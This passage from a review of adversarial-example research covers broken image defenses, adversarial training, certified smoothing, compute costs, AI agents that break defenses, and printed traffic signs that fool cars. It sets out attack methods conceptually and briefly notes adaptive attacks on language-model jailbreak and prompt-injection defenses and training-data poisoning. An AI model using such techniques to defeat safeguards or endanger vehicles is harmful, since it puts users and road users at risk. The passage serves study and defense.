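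Athalye and colleagues listed signs of hidden gradients that authors and reviewers can look for. One sign is that a single-step attack beats a many-step attack. Another is that random guessing finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Accuracy should also drop noticeably as the attacker is allowed to change the image more, and fall to zero when there is no limit. These checks can show that an evaluation has failed, often from results already in the paper, but they can't prove that a defense works.

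### Thirteen defenses whose authors knew the problem

Evaluations did improve. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still got past all thirteen defenses they chose from those accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, even though ten had been tested adaptively. Twelve worked on images, and the other detected tampering with speech recordings.

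The size of the drop varied a good deal. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10:

| Defense | Approach | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest signals in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks that each answer a yes-or-no question | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Combines networks trained to differ from each other | 48.4% | 0% |
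| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference | Blends the image with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Trains a separate detector for each class | 55% | 37% |

k-Winners Take All was designed to hide the gradient. A tiny change to the image alters which signals are largest, so the network's output jumps and the gradient at any one point is useless. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image.

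Tramèr and colleagues broke the ensemble diversity defense mostly by running a standard attack properly. The defenders had run theirs for ten steps. Increasing the step size alone cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 50 steps lowered it to 20%, 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. A different kind of attack, repeated a few times, brought it to zero. None of this required a new idea, and they concluded that the problem with defense evaluations was method, since the necessary tools already existed.

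Asymmetrical adversarial training may be the most instructive failure, because the defenders seemed to have done everything right. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand attack. The flaw was in the goal the defenders set for their own attack. To pass off a cat as a dog, an attacker has to raise the dog detector's score above the others. The defenders' attack only raised the highest score among the wrong classes, so the cat detector's score could rise just as much and leave the answer unchanged. An attack that targeted one wrong class at a time cut accuracy from 55% to 37%. The defense still provides some protection, and Tramèr and colleagues don't claim that the techniques they attacked are all worthless.

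They also warn against turning their attacks into a standard test, arguing that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that happens to stop it. AutoAttack, the best automated tool at the time, was tested on four of the same defenses and only partly succeeded against two that they had broken completely by hand.

The thirteen defenses can't be used to estimate how often published defenses fail, because Tramèr and colleagues chose them to illustrate different ideas. The ICLR 2018 result is better evidence because it covers every defense of its kind at one conference, and attacks succeeded against seven of the nine.

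### Errors that needed no attack to find

*(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes an attack on a defense accepted at one of the leading security conferences. Carlini reduced the defense's accuracy to 0% by changing one line of the evaluation code. The defenders replied that the released code was incomplete and added a component that their paper had not described. Carlini broke the new version with another one-line change. The defenders then made much larger changes to the code, and he broke that version by disabling a single line.

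Readers could see from the paper's reported results, without running the code, that something was wrong. The paper reported more than 60% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the attacker can turn every image into the same gray square by setting every pixel to 0.5. A classifier that receives the same square every time must give the same answer every time, so with ten digits, no defense can be right more than about 10% of the time.

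The same paper reported 83% accuracy on ordinary images and 94% on images under attack. The authors attributed the difference to their defense removing noise. Carlini pointed out that, if so, leaving the image unchanged would be a stronger attack than the ones they had used.

He found an even stranger claim in a defense paper from the previous year's conference. The paper reported that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though a change of 1 is enough to turn any image into any other.

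*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also get past language-model defenses against jailbreaks and against malicious instructions hidden in text the model processes.

### Getting accepted and being right

The broken conference defenses described since 2018 had all passed selective peer review. Getting them accepted was easier than getting their claims right, and those claims often failed soon after publication.

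*Obfuscated Gradients*, an attack paper, won a best paper award at ICML 2018, according to Acolyer's 2018 blog summary. Reviewers also accepted seven defenses from the same round of research, but only the attack paper's main claims held up.

Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, gives several reasons why reviewers accept flawed defenses. Evaluating a defense is difficult, and checking someone else's evaluation is harder. There are also too few expert reviewers. He estimates that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS were each receiving 50 to 100 defense submissions, so some were bound to go to reviewers who couldn't judge them. If a conference received 75 flawed defenses and reviewers missed the flaw in one out of ten, it would publish seven or eight of them.

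Authors have little reason to look hard for flaws in their own defenses. Someone who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it has a negative result, which Carlini says people don't accept for publication. If another researcher breaks the same defense after it is published, that researcher may have an attack paper. Carlini argues that thorough tests take time, that nobody requires them, and that a successful one only shows the author that the defense doesn't work. He doesn't accuse anyone of testing badly on purpose.

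Carlini writes that he and three colleagues spent two months breaking the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study. Even if all four worked full time, that is about eight months of one person's work, or less than three weeks per defense. Breaking a defense can therefore take an expert much less work than developing it did. But the thirteen breaks were published as one paper, and a simple break may not be enough for a paper at a major conference. Carlini called his first attack on the 2024 defense "entirely uninteresting".

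### The defenders' complaint

Researchers who work on defenses often feel that reviewers are too hard on them, yet reviewers also miss errors in defense papers. Carlini's 2020 essay suggests how both can happen. As far as he could tell, a defense paper had to claim that its defense worked under every threat model to be accepted, preferably with very high accuracy. He knew of good papers on defenses for more restricted settings that no conference would take, and he thought that any paper claiming strong results under every threat model was wrong.

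If Carlini is right, reviewers were rejecting modest claims that might be true while accepting sweeping ones that were almost certainly false. That would make honest defense papers hard to publish even as broken ones kept appearing. This is one experienced researcher's impression, not a count of review decisions. It still deserves some weight because he has broken more than thirty published defenses and has no obvious reason to make excuses for defenders.

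He does not want defenders to choose which attacks they face. Even a defense with a restricted threat model must withstand every attack that threat model allows.

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that the long series of broken defenses has made reviewers so skeptical that a new defense has to be almost perfect. Reviewers often suspect, even without evidence, that a defense was tested too weakly, and its authors can rarely run enough new experiments in the short time they have to respond. If the paper is accepted, a later attack may still discredit it. Eykholt and colleagues think this leaves researchers with little motivation to improve defenses.

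Eykholt and colleagues say that attack papers get much gentler treatment than defense papers. Their example is a USENIX Security 2023 paper about a hospital system that looks for improper access to patient records. In that paper, the attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows how the detection model works internally and hides one improper request among many harmless ones. Eykholt and colleagues doubt that a doctor or nurse would have that kind of access to a security system. The attacker also needs to know much of the hospital's access log. In a typical week, 30% of the log is about 24,700 requests, but a doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe only 140.

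This is a fair criticism of that paper, but the paper is only one example, which Eykholt and colleagues chose and describe as representative. They also don't compare reviews of attack papers with reviews of defense papers. The impossible figures at IEEE S&P show that reviewers' suspicion, however common, doesn't reliably catch even elementary mistakes. Reviewers who distrust all defenses but can't tell a good evaluation from a bad one will accept some broken defenses as well as reject some sound ones.

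Eykholt and colleagues also object to the assumptions used to judge defenses. In practice, a model is one part of a larger system, and the people who run it can watch for suspicious behavior, such as a user who sends thousands of nearly identical queries. Athalye and colleagues hold that any convincing threat model should assume the attacker at least knows the model's design and can send it queries, and that artificially limiting the attacker's computing power makes no sense. Under those assumptions, a defense that only makes attacks slower or easier to notice gets little credit, although it could be useful to a company.

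That objection doesn't apply to the ICLR defenses, because their authors claimed the defenses would resist attackers with full access to the model. But if Carlini's account of reviewers is accurate, they might have rejected those papers had the claims been more limited.

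## Defenses that lasted, and what they cost

Two kinds of defense have held up much better than most under years of attacks. Adversarial training trains a network on adversarial examples, and later attacks have lowered the accuracy reported for its best-known version by only a few percentage points. Randomized smoothing adds noise to the input and comes with a proof of robustness to small changes in the input. Both usually need far more computation than the attacks on them do.

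### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a digit classifier on images from their one-step attack, but slower attacks usually fool networks trained that way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained against a many-step attack instead. They wrote the goal as

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y) ].

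The expression after "min over θ of" is the adversarial risk defined earlier, and training looks for the network parameters θ that minimize it. Nobody can compute the inner maximum for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD).

On CIFAR-10, the attack can change each color value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by up to 8. It starts at a random point in that range and takes seven steps of size 2, following the gradient. After each step, it moves any value that has left the range back to the nearest limit. For example, a value that is originally 100 must stay between 92 and 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient points toward a higher value every time. The first two steps take it to 105 and 107. The third would take it to 109, so the attack sets it to 108. After the seventh step, the training program updates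 the network using the altered image and its correct label. The program runs a new attack on every image in every round of training because the network keeps changing.

Each step needs a forward pass, which computes the network's answer and its error, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. The steps can't run in parallel because each one starts from the image the previous one produced.

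The finished network got 87.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images right, compared with 95.2% for the same design trained normally. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

Versions of the recipe that used less computation failed. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against the one-step attack resisted that attack but not PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes returned the same answer for every image. The method therefore needs a large network as well as many steps, and a larger network requires more computation for every pass.

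Mądry and colleagues had no proof that their defense was robust. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final errors were all similar, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no other attack relying on gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that a few isolated and much more harmful points could still exist, which random starts are unlikely to find. In 2017 the evidence for this defense was a search that had found nothing worse, and many defenses that were later broken had much the same kind of evidence.

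### What later attacks found

Mądry and colleagues released their code and invited other researchers to attack their networks in a public challenge. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, reports that it became common to test new attacks on these models. It also introduced a leaderboard that tests every defense with the same program, AutoAttack. The program runs four attacks in turn, each on the images on which the earlier ones failed. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, another searches for the smallest change that fools the network, and the last needs no gradient. In the 2020 edition of RobustBench, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model had 44.04% accuracy under these attacks, less than two points below what they had claimed.

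Croce and colleagues exclude from the leaderboard any model that has a zero gradient, uses randomness, or solves an optimization problem each time it classifies an image. Testing such a model properly requires an attack designed for it. These rules keep out many of the failed techniques described in the last section, but also randomized smoothing.

AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, even for the models it accepts. It measured 18.50% robust accuracy for a k-Winners Take All network. Croce and colleagues noticed that the gradient-free attack had done much better than the others, which is a sign of hidden gradients. They reran it with 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. An attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for this defense lowered accuracy further.

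Adversarial training can also mask gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a framework for automated robustness testing, cites a finding that TRADES, a popular variant, does so under some settings. The general method has lasted through many tests of many versions, but each new version still needs its own evaluation.

### The best result so far

In July 2026, the leaderboard listed 98 CIFAR-10 models tested against changes of up to 8 levels per color value (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). The best model classified 93.6% of ordinary images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack.

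Nearly all of that comes from a model that scored 73.71% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024). CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used generative models to produce hundreds of millions more. They trained the network on 500 million samples, attacking each one with 10 steps of PGD. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

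*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added the last 1.57 points with almost no extra computation, by inserting a small operation throughout the finished model. Wherever an internal signal is close to its average, the operation replaces it with the average, so an attacker can't use small variations there. This gain deserves more caution than the rest of the score because the operation's gradient is zero near the average, as it was for the defense that rounded pixels. AutoAttack's gradient-free attack gives some protection against a misleading result, but the k-Winners Take All result shows that it may not be enough.

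More computing alone probably won't take accuracy much higher. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90%, and reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations. The researchers estimate that 25,000 of the best current chips would need about 3,000 years to do this.

Bartoldson and colleagues also looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their model. Three members of the team tried to classify the altered images and often got them wrong too. If people are right on every image the model gets right, their average accuracy on the full test set would be about 90%. The team judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer clearly matched their labels. Without those images, the model's accuracy under attack rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. There were only three raters,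 all from the research team, but the result suggests that some reasonable answers are counted as failures under the usual bound on image changes.

Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared robust CIFAR-10 models with normally trained networks of the same or a similar design and found them 7.6 points less accurate on average. The gap was 7.9 points when only networks of the same design were compared, and 14 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred kinds of object. The field's most successful practical defense therefore falls short of the standard that Zhang says reviewers apply.

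### Randomized smoothing

A proof removes the need to guess what a better attack would find. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier g from any classifier f. To classify an image, g makes many noisy copies of it, runs f on each and returns the most common answer. The noise shifts each copy's color values, which range from 0 to 1, by random amounts from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Other researchers had already proved weaker guarantees for this technique.

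Let p be a lower bound on the probability that f gives the top answer on a noisy copy. If p is more than one half, g gives the same answer for every change whose L2 size is less than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, because 90% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its center. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. A change of that size could move one color value by 163 of its 255 levels, or a hundred values by 16 levels each.

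The proof considers what an attacker can do to the vote. Changing the image by δ moves the center of the cloud of noisy copies from x to x + δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so f can't answer very differently on the new one. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes, among all those that give the top answer with probability p at x. It is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and after the move it still gives the top answer with probability

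Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In our example, a change of size 0.3 lowers the share of votes from 90% to about 75%. At size 0.64 the share reaches 50%, and an attack can start to succeed. Any other classifier with the same p keeps at least as many votes, so the proof holds whatever network is inside f.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Sampling was useless for the digit classifier because an attacker could pick one of the rare changes that worked. It is enough here because g's answer is a vote over random noise, and the proof depends only on how that vote would go on the unaltered image. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the top answer and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. For a lower bound of 0.9, about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies have to agree. If all of them agree, the bound is about 0.99993 and the radius is 1.9 for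 σ = 0.5. Certifying a larger radius takes more copies or more noise.

More noise gives larger radii but makes the images harder to recognize. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, the best settings gave these results:

| L2 radius | Images certified and correct | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
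| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

### What the certificate covers

Within the radius, the certificate covers every possible change, including those from attacks that nobody has invented yet. A defender can publish it for other people to check, just as an attacker can publish δ. The 162 defense papers in the certified robustness review show that papers with proofs do get published.

The guarantee is for L2 changes, and a radius that seems large in L2 can allow only small changes to each color value. Changing all 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels, which the leaderboard allows, is an L2 change of 1.74. A radius of 0.64 covers such changes only up to about 3 levels per value. A better proof can't enlarge the radius, because Cohen and colleagues show that for any change larger than the radius R, some classifier with the same vote would fail.

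A certified answer can also be wrong, because a certificate only guarantees that small changes won't alter it. For each image, there is up to a 0.1% chance that unlucky sampling made the stated radius too large. The system also declines to answer when the vote is close, so an attacker who can't change the answer may still be able to push the vote close enough to a tie that the system often gives none. That would get prohibited content through a filter that passes anything it can't classify.

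Randomized smoothing also works against some other threats. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends it to attackers who change the labels in the training data. Each extension needs its own kind of noise and measure of distance, so defending against a new threat usually requires a new proof.

### Counting the passes

By a rough calculation, a defense can take 1,100 times as much computing as an attack. Attacking 1,000 images for 100 steps each takes 100,000 forward-and-backward passes. Adversarial training that goes through 50,000 images 200 times, with 10 attack steps and one update for each image, takes 50,000 × 200 × 11, or 110 million passes.

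Not all passes cost the same, so Bartoldson and colleagues count everything in forward passes. A backward pass costs about as much as one forward pass if it only has to find the gradient for the image, and about twice as much if it also has to update the network. An attack step therefore costs 2 and an ordinary training update costs 3. Their own version of adversarial training, which uses TRADES and 10 attack steps, costs 27 for each image. Applied to several jobs, their prices give:

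| Job | Forward passes, in millions | Compared with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1,000 images for 100 steps | 0.2 | 1 |
| Ordinary training, 50,000 images, 200 rounds | 30 | 150 |
| The same, with a one-step attack | 50 | 250 |
| The same, with a 10-step attack | 230 | 1,150 |
| The same, with a 10-step attack and TRADES | 270 | 1,350 |
| Certifying 10,000 images by smoothing | 1,000 | 5,000 |
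| The 73.71% model, 500 million samples | 13,500 | 67,500 |

The estimate of 1,100 is about right for a modest defense and far too low for the best one. Much of the gap comes from ordinary training, which already takes 150 times as much compute as the attack. Any paper that has to train a network needs most of that compute, while an attacker can usually download the network that the defenders trained. TRADES with 10 steps multiplies the compute for ordinary training by nine.

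At the chip speed that Bartoldson and colleagues assume, the 10²¹ operations of training would keep one chip busy for 27 days, while the attack on 1,000 images would take about 35 seconds. Real programs run slower, but the ratio would be similar. For the whole paper, they used much more computation than for its best model, over 10²² operations on hundreds of training runs.

For smoothing, most of the extra computation comes after training. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image, so the full test set of 10,000 would take about 42 hours on one graphics card. An ImageNet image took 110 seconds, and they certified only 500 of them. A prediction without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 noisy copies of each image, but the system gave no answer for 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, that fell to 1%.

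### Training for less

Researchers have found ways to reduce the computation that adversarial training needs. *Fast is better than free*, which is on the 2020 RobustBench leaderboard, revisits training with a one-step attack. By the counts above, one-step training needs less than a quarter as many passes as 10-step training. The paper's fairly small network scored 43.21%, less than a point below Mądry and colleagues' much larger one.

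A network trained against a one-step attack may learn to resist only that attack, as Mądry and colleagues had seen. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares one-step and 10-step training on CIFAR-100, using AutoAttack at four perturbation bounds. At the smallest bound, a one-step method called N-FGSM scored 22.68% and 10-step training scored 23.78%. At the largest bound, N-FGSM fell to 0%, while 10-step training scored 4.13%. The thesis proposes a correction that raised the one-step result to 3.46%. So a defender can avoid most of the computation at small bounds and lose about a percentage point of accuracy, but has to watch for sudden failure at larger ones.

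Choosing network size more carefully also helps. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous best score with 20% less compute. With the same compute as the previous best, they beat its score by about a point, using a network less than a third of the size.

These savings reduce the compute needed for a respectable defense paper, but not for a record-setting one, because the record holders used the compute they saved to train larger networks on more data.

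### When the attack is the expensive part

The ratio of 1,100 assumes a small, quick attack, and a careful one can take much more computation. In their strongest test on MNIST, Mądry and colleagues ran 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. For 10,000 images, that takes 20 million forward-and-backward passes, which lowers the ratio to about 5.

Some defenses take a lot of computing to attack, even when the attack succeeds. The attack on k-Winners Take All, for example, needed 20,000 random points to get a usable gradient. If an attack did this at each of 100 steps, it would run the network two million times per image. Attacking about a hundred images would then use as much computing as the whole adversarial training run in our example. If the defenders haven't released a trained model, the attackers also have to repeat the defenders' training before they can start.

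Attack research can also require more computation than defense research when the attack takes place during training. Testing whether a few harmful documents planted in a language model's training text change its behavior can require training the model from scratch. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that training a language model takes 6 operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word). For Llama-7B, with 6.7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, this comes to about 4 × 10²² operations, up to 40 times what the best CIFAR-10 defense needed. Comparing four different amounts of harmful text with a clean model would take five such training runs.

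A real attacker wouldn't pay for the training runs, because the company that trains the model does. So an attack can be cheap to carry out even though a paper that demonstrates it is very expensive. Researchers can save money by using smaller models, but then they have to argue that the result carries over to larger ones. Testing a defense against this kind of poisoning would require similar training runs, so neither attack nor defense researchers have much of an advantage in computing costs.

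### Attacks written by AI agents

Computing often costs less than the researchers' time, which AI systems may now reduce. *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether a language model can break published image defenses by itself. Its makers found 211 suitable papers with public code but could run the code from only 46. The rest usually relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. The benchmark has 51 implementations of these defenses, and another 24 that experts had rewritten as clear exercises for students.

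An AI agent gets the defense's code and 1,000 images to alter. It has to run the defense, get a usable gradient from it, try a one-step attack, and then try a many-step attack. It succeeds if accuracy falls below half of its original level. The best agent on the published code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got 31 of the 51 defenses running, found a usable gradient for 22, and succeeded with a one-step attack on 13 and a many-step attack on 11. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 student exercises but fewer of the real defenses, so untidy code was a large part of the difficulty. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written in an early version of TensorFlow, a programming library.

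The agents also never found the right fix when a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the problem that had misled so many defenders. Giving them the paper in which human experts had broken the same defense didn't help much.

Running an agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. At the highest price, trying all 51 would cost about $190, or roughly $17 for each of the 11 defenses broken. Carlini and three colleagues had needed two months to break thirteen defenses, though those breaks were much harder to find. The results date from early 2025, and language models have become much better at programming since, so agents can probably break more than 11 of the 51 now.

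Cheap attacks don't necessarily make attack papers easier to publish. According to *AutoAdvExBench*, researchers already don't consider breaking a single defense a contribution, and published attack papers tend to reveal a new kind of failure that affects eight or more defenses. If anyone can break an ordinary defense for a few dollars, reviewers will probably care even less about individual breaks. Attack papers would then depend more on working out why a defense fails, which is the part agents did worst.

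Automated attacks make a defense less work to test, but not to train. Authors could run an agent on their own defense before submitting it, and reviewers could ask to see the result. That would catch mistakes like the ones Carlini fixed with a single line of code, though reviewers might also expect more experiments. A defense that survives an agent has still survived only one more attack, and the 2025 agents were weakest on hidden gradients, where defenders most need help. Certified defenses are different because even a better agent can't find a harmful change inside the certified radius if none exists.

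## Road signs and text: carrying an attack to a new domain

If breaking another image defense is no longer enough to get a paper published, a researcher can look for a kind of system that nobody has attacked yet. In their 2019 guide to testing defenses, Carlini and colleagues described attack research as the study of adversarial examples "on new domains or under new threat models". They wrote that this research had flourished, while progress on defenses had been comparatively slow.

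Researchers who carry an attack to a new domain tend to take a known attack, choose a system on which nobody has tried it, adapt it to whatever an attacker could change there, and report a high success rate. Much of the work goes into the adaptation. Someone who wants to fool a car can't edit the pixels in its camera, so they have to print a sign that works from many distances and angles. Readers can see every altered word, so text has no equivalent of a pixel change too small to notice.

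### A borrowed attack and a real car

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) asked whether printed speed limit signs could fool the sign-recognition system of a car on the market. They borrowed most of their method. Carlini and Wagner had published the underlying attack in 2016. Expectation over Transformation, a 2017 technique, helps such an attack work outdoors by searching for a single change that fools the classifier on average over many random angles, sizes and lighting levels. Another team had already combined the two in 2018 and scaled the result up to full-size road signs.

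Most of what Morgulis and colleagues added came from working with road signs. They restricted the changes to shades of gray, because color would stand out against a speed sign's black digits and white background, while gray smudges look like wear. They couldn't print hundreds of signs, so they showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed them from various positions and ran the photographs through a second classifier. About 100 fooled it from more than 90% of the positions, and the team chose by hand which of these to print.

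They then drove a car past the printed signs on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h. They counted a sign as a success if the car read it as the speed limit the attackers had chosen, or if the recognition system unexpectedly froze for about a minute. If the car ignored the sign, they counted a failure. About 40% of the signs succeeded, and those did so on almost every lap.

The 40% is the share of a small group of signs already selected from 1,500, so a newly generated sign would be much less likely to work. That matters little for the question they asked, since a real attacker needs only one good sign and could make the same selection. A car that misreads a printed sign lap after lap is enough to establish an existential claim. But they tested only one car, so the result can't show how common the weakness is.

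The search method was already known, as was the fact that altered signs can fool a neural network. The new parts were the practical steps for turning an image file into a working sign and the observation that a production car failed. An attack paper that stays within one domain has no such observation and usually has to justify itself by improving on earlier attacks.

### Six attack papers for every defense paper

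Many papers of this kind are about driving. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) collected 53 papers from 2017 to 2021 on the security of the AI components in self-driving systems. Of these, 48 presented new attacks and 8 presented defenses, including 3 that did both. That is six attack papers for every defense paper, compared with 1.24 in Zhang's pooled count and roughly two or three at the security conferences.

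Part of the difference arises because Shen and colleagues included a defense only if it was designed against attacks on driving systems. General research on adversarial training therefore doesn't count, although a carmaker could use it. General attacks on image classifiers don't count either, but researchers have repeatedly adapted those to driving, whereas only one of the eight defense papers adapted adversarial training. About half of the attacks they collected alter the surface of an object, for example with stickers or a printed poster. Shen and colleagues suggest that this approach is popular because it is the most direct physical version of changing pixels.

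According to Shen and colleagues, an attack on a car has to cross two gaps. The attacker must first turn a change in pixels into something physical that has the same effect on the camera image. Then the model's mistake has to change how the car drives, which it may not do if later steps in the software correct it. Most papers dealt only with the physical part. By Shen and colleagues' count, 25.4% of the papers tested the effect on the whole vehicle, as did 7.4% of those on camera-based object detection, the most popular target. Almost all attack papers on drones and speech recognition tested the whole system. Only three of the eight papers on driving defenses tried an adaptive attack.

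The earliest paper in the collection, from 2017, claimed there was "no need to worry" about adversarial examples in the object detectors of self-driving cars. Shen and colleagues treat this claim as overturned, because two teams fooled such detectors with physical signs in 2018. Those teams showed that a detector could miss a STOP sign, but they did not show that a car would drive through it.

### From missed frames to a missed STOP sign

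In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested this in a simulator. The study comes from the same university group as Shen and colleagues' review. They chose three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, that hide a STOP sign from an object detector, a network that finds and labels the objects in an image. They tested five pairings of these attacks with four detectors. They printed the signs, filmed them from the road at distances from 45 meters down to 4, and recorded how often each detector found the sign in each distance range. They then used those detection rates in a simulated car with software for tracking objects, planning and braking.

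The attacks succeeded between 5.2% and 71.2% of the time when measured frame by frame. But none made the car run the STOP sign in the simulator at 25 to 35 miles per hour.

The main reason was the tracking software, which drops a registered object only after the detector has missed it for a set number of frames in a row. A hiding attack therefore has to make the detector miss the sign in that many consecutive frames before the car has to start braking, which at 30 miles per hour is about 15 meters from the sign. Between 15 and 20 meters, one of the detectors still found the SIB-altered sign in 90.4% of frames.

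The 71.2% is also less impressive than it looks. It is RP2's average success over nine stretches of road against an older detector, YOLO v2. The attack scored about 100% in the five farthest stretches, beyond 20 meters, but the detector never found an ordinary STOP sign there either. Over the four nearer stretches, the average is 35%. Between 10 and 20 meters, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

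In the same study, Wang and colleagues used what they had learned to build a better attack. Earlier teams had designed their signs to work equally well at every apparent size, but a sign looks small for most of a car's approach. Its width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so it doubles as the car goes from 40 meters to 20 and doubles again from 20 to 10. The second doubling covers twice as many pixel widths in half the time, so the sign appears at each width in a quarter as many frames. The number of frames in which the sign is s pixels wide is therefore proportional to 1/s².

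The new attack used this distribution and focused on the distances at which missing the sign could still affect braking. Across six combinations of attack, detector and speed, the average rate at which the car ran the sign rose from zero to about 70%, and the rate reached 100% in three of the combinations.

Both the zero and the 70% depend on the software in the simulator, so neither is a forecast for real cars. With gentler braking and different tracker settings, one of the original attacks made the car run the sign in half of the simulations.

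### Four cars on a parking garage

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at NDSS 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) then tried the same three attacks on four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024. These were transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds the sign using one recognition model (the surrogate) and uses it on another. This is the realistic way to attack a car whose software is secret.

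Two of the cars recognized STOP signs and three recognized speed limit signs, with one car doing both, so there were five functions to attack. Testing each function with three attacks and two surrogate models made 30 combinations. The team drove past each sign three times on the roof of a parking garage. Two combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 had no effect in any run. That is a success rate of 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported transfer success rates averaging 51.6%.

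| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The original success rates did not predict which attack would work. FTE had by far the highest reported transfer rate, and its inventors had already fooled a commercial car with it, but it failed on all four of these cars. RP2 had the lowest rate, yet one version of it hid a STOP sign from a popular car every time.

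The comparison between 6.67% and 51.6% needs some care because the original figures came from academic models, mostly tested frame by frame, and fooling those is easier than making a whole car miss a sign. None of the three teams had released code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from those teams. When they repeated the original tests, their versions of RP2 and FTE performed almost exactly as reported and their version of SIB did better, so mistakes in rebuilding the attacks probably don't explain the failures. Three runs are few, but Wang and colleagues note that earlier tests on commercial cars had used only one.

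The overall rate also hides that both successes were on the same car. All 18 combinations with speed limit signs failed, while 2 of the 12 with STOP signs worked. An attacker who tried all six altered STOP signs on that car would have found those two, but none worked on the other car that recognizes STOP signs. The results suggest that the attacks mostly don't work on commercial cars, though the owner of the one vulnerable model still has reason for concern.

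### Every moment or only one

While looking for an explanation, the team found that three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had passed its location. The team showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot, where these cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking software would have dropped the sign after about three seconds.

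This makes a sign much harder to hide. The attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because one detection is enough for the car to store it. Faking a sign becomes easier, because the car has to make the mistake only once.

Suppose there are m such moments, and that the attack works with probability p at each, independently of the others. Then:

chance of hiding a sign = pᵐ

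chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

With 20 moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A faking attack that works only 10% of the time at each moment succeeds overall with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, which makes it about seven times more likely to succeed than the hiding attack.

Wang and colleagues prove that, under this model, faking is never harder than hiding if both have the same success rate at each moment, because hiding has to succeed at every moment and faking only has to succeed once. Even with only five moments and an even chance at each, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking 97%.

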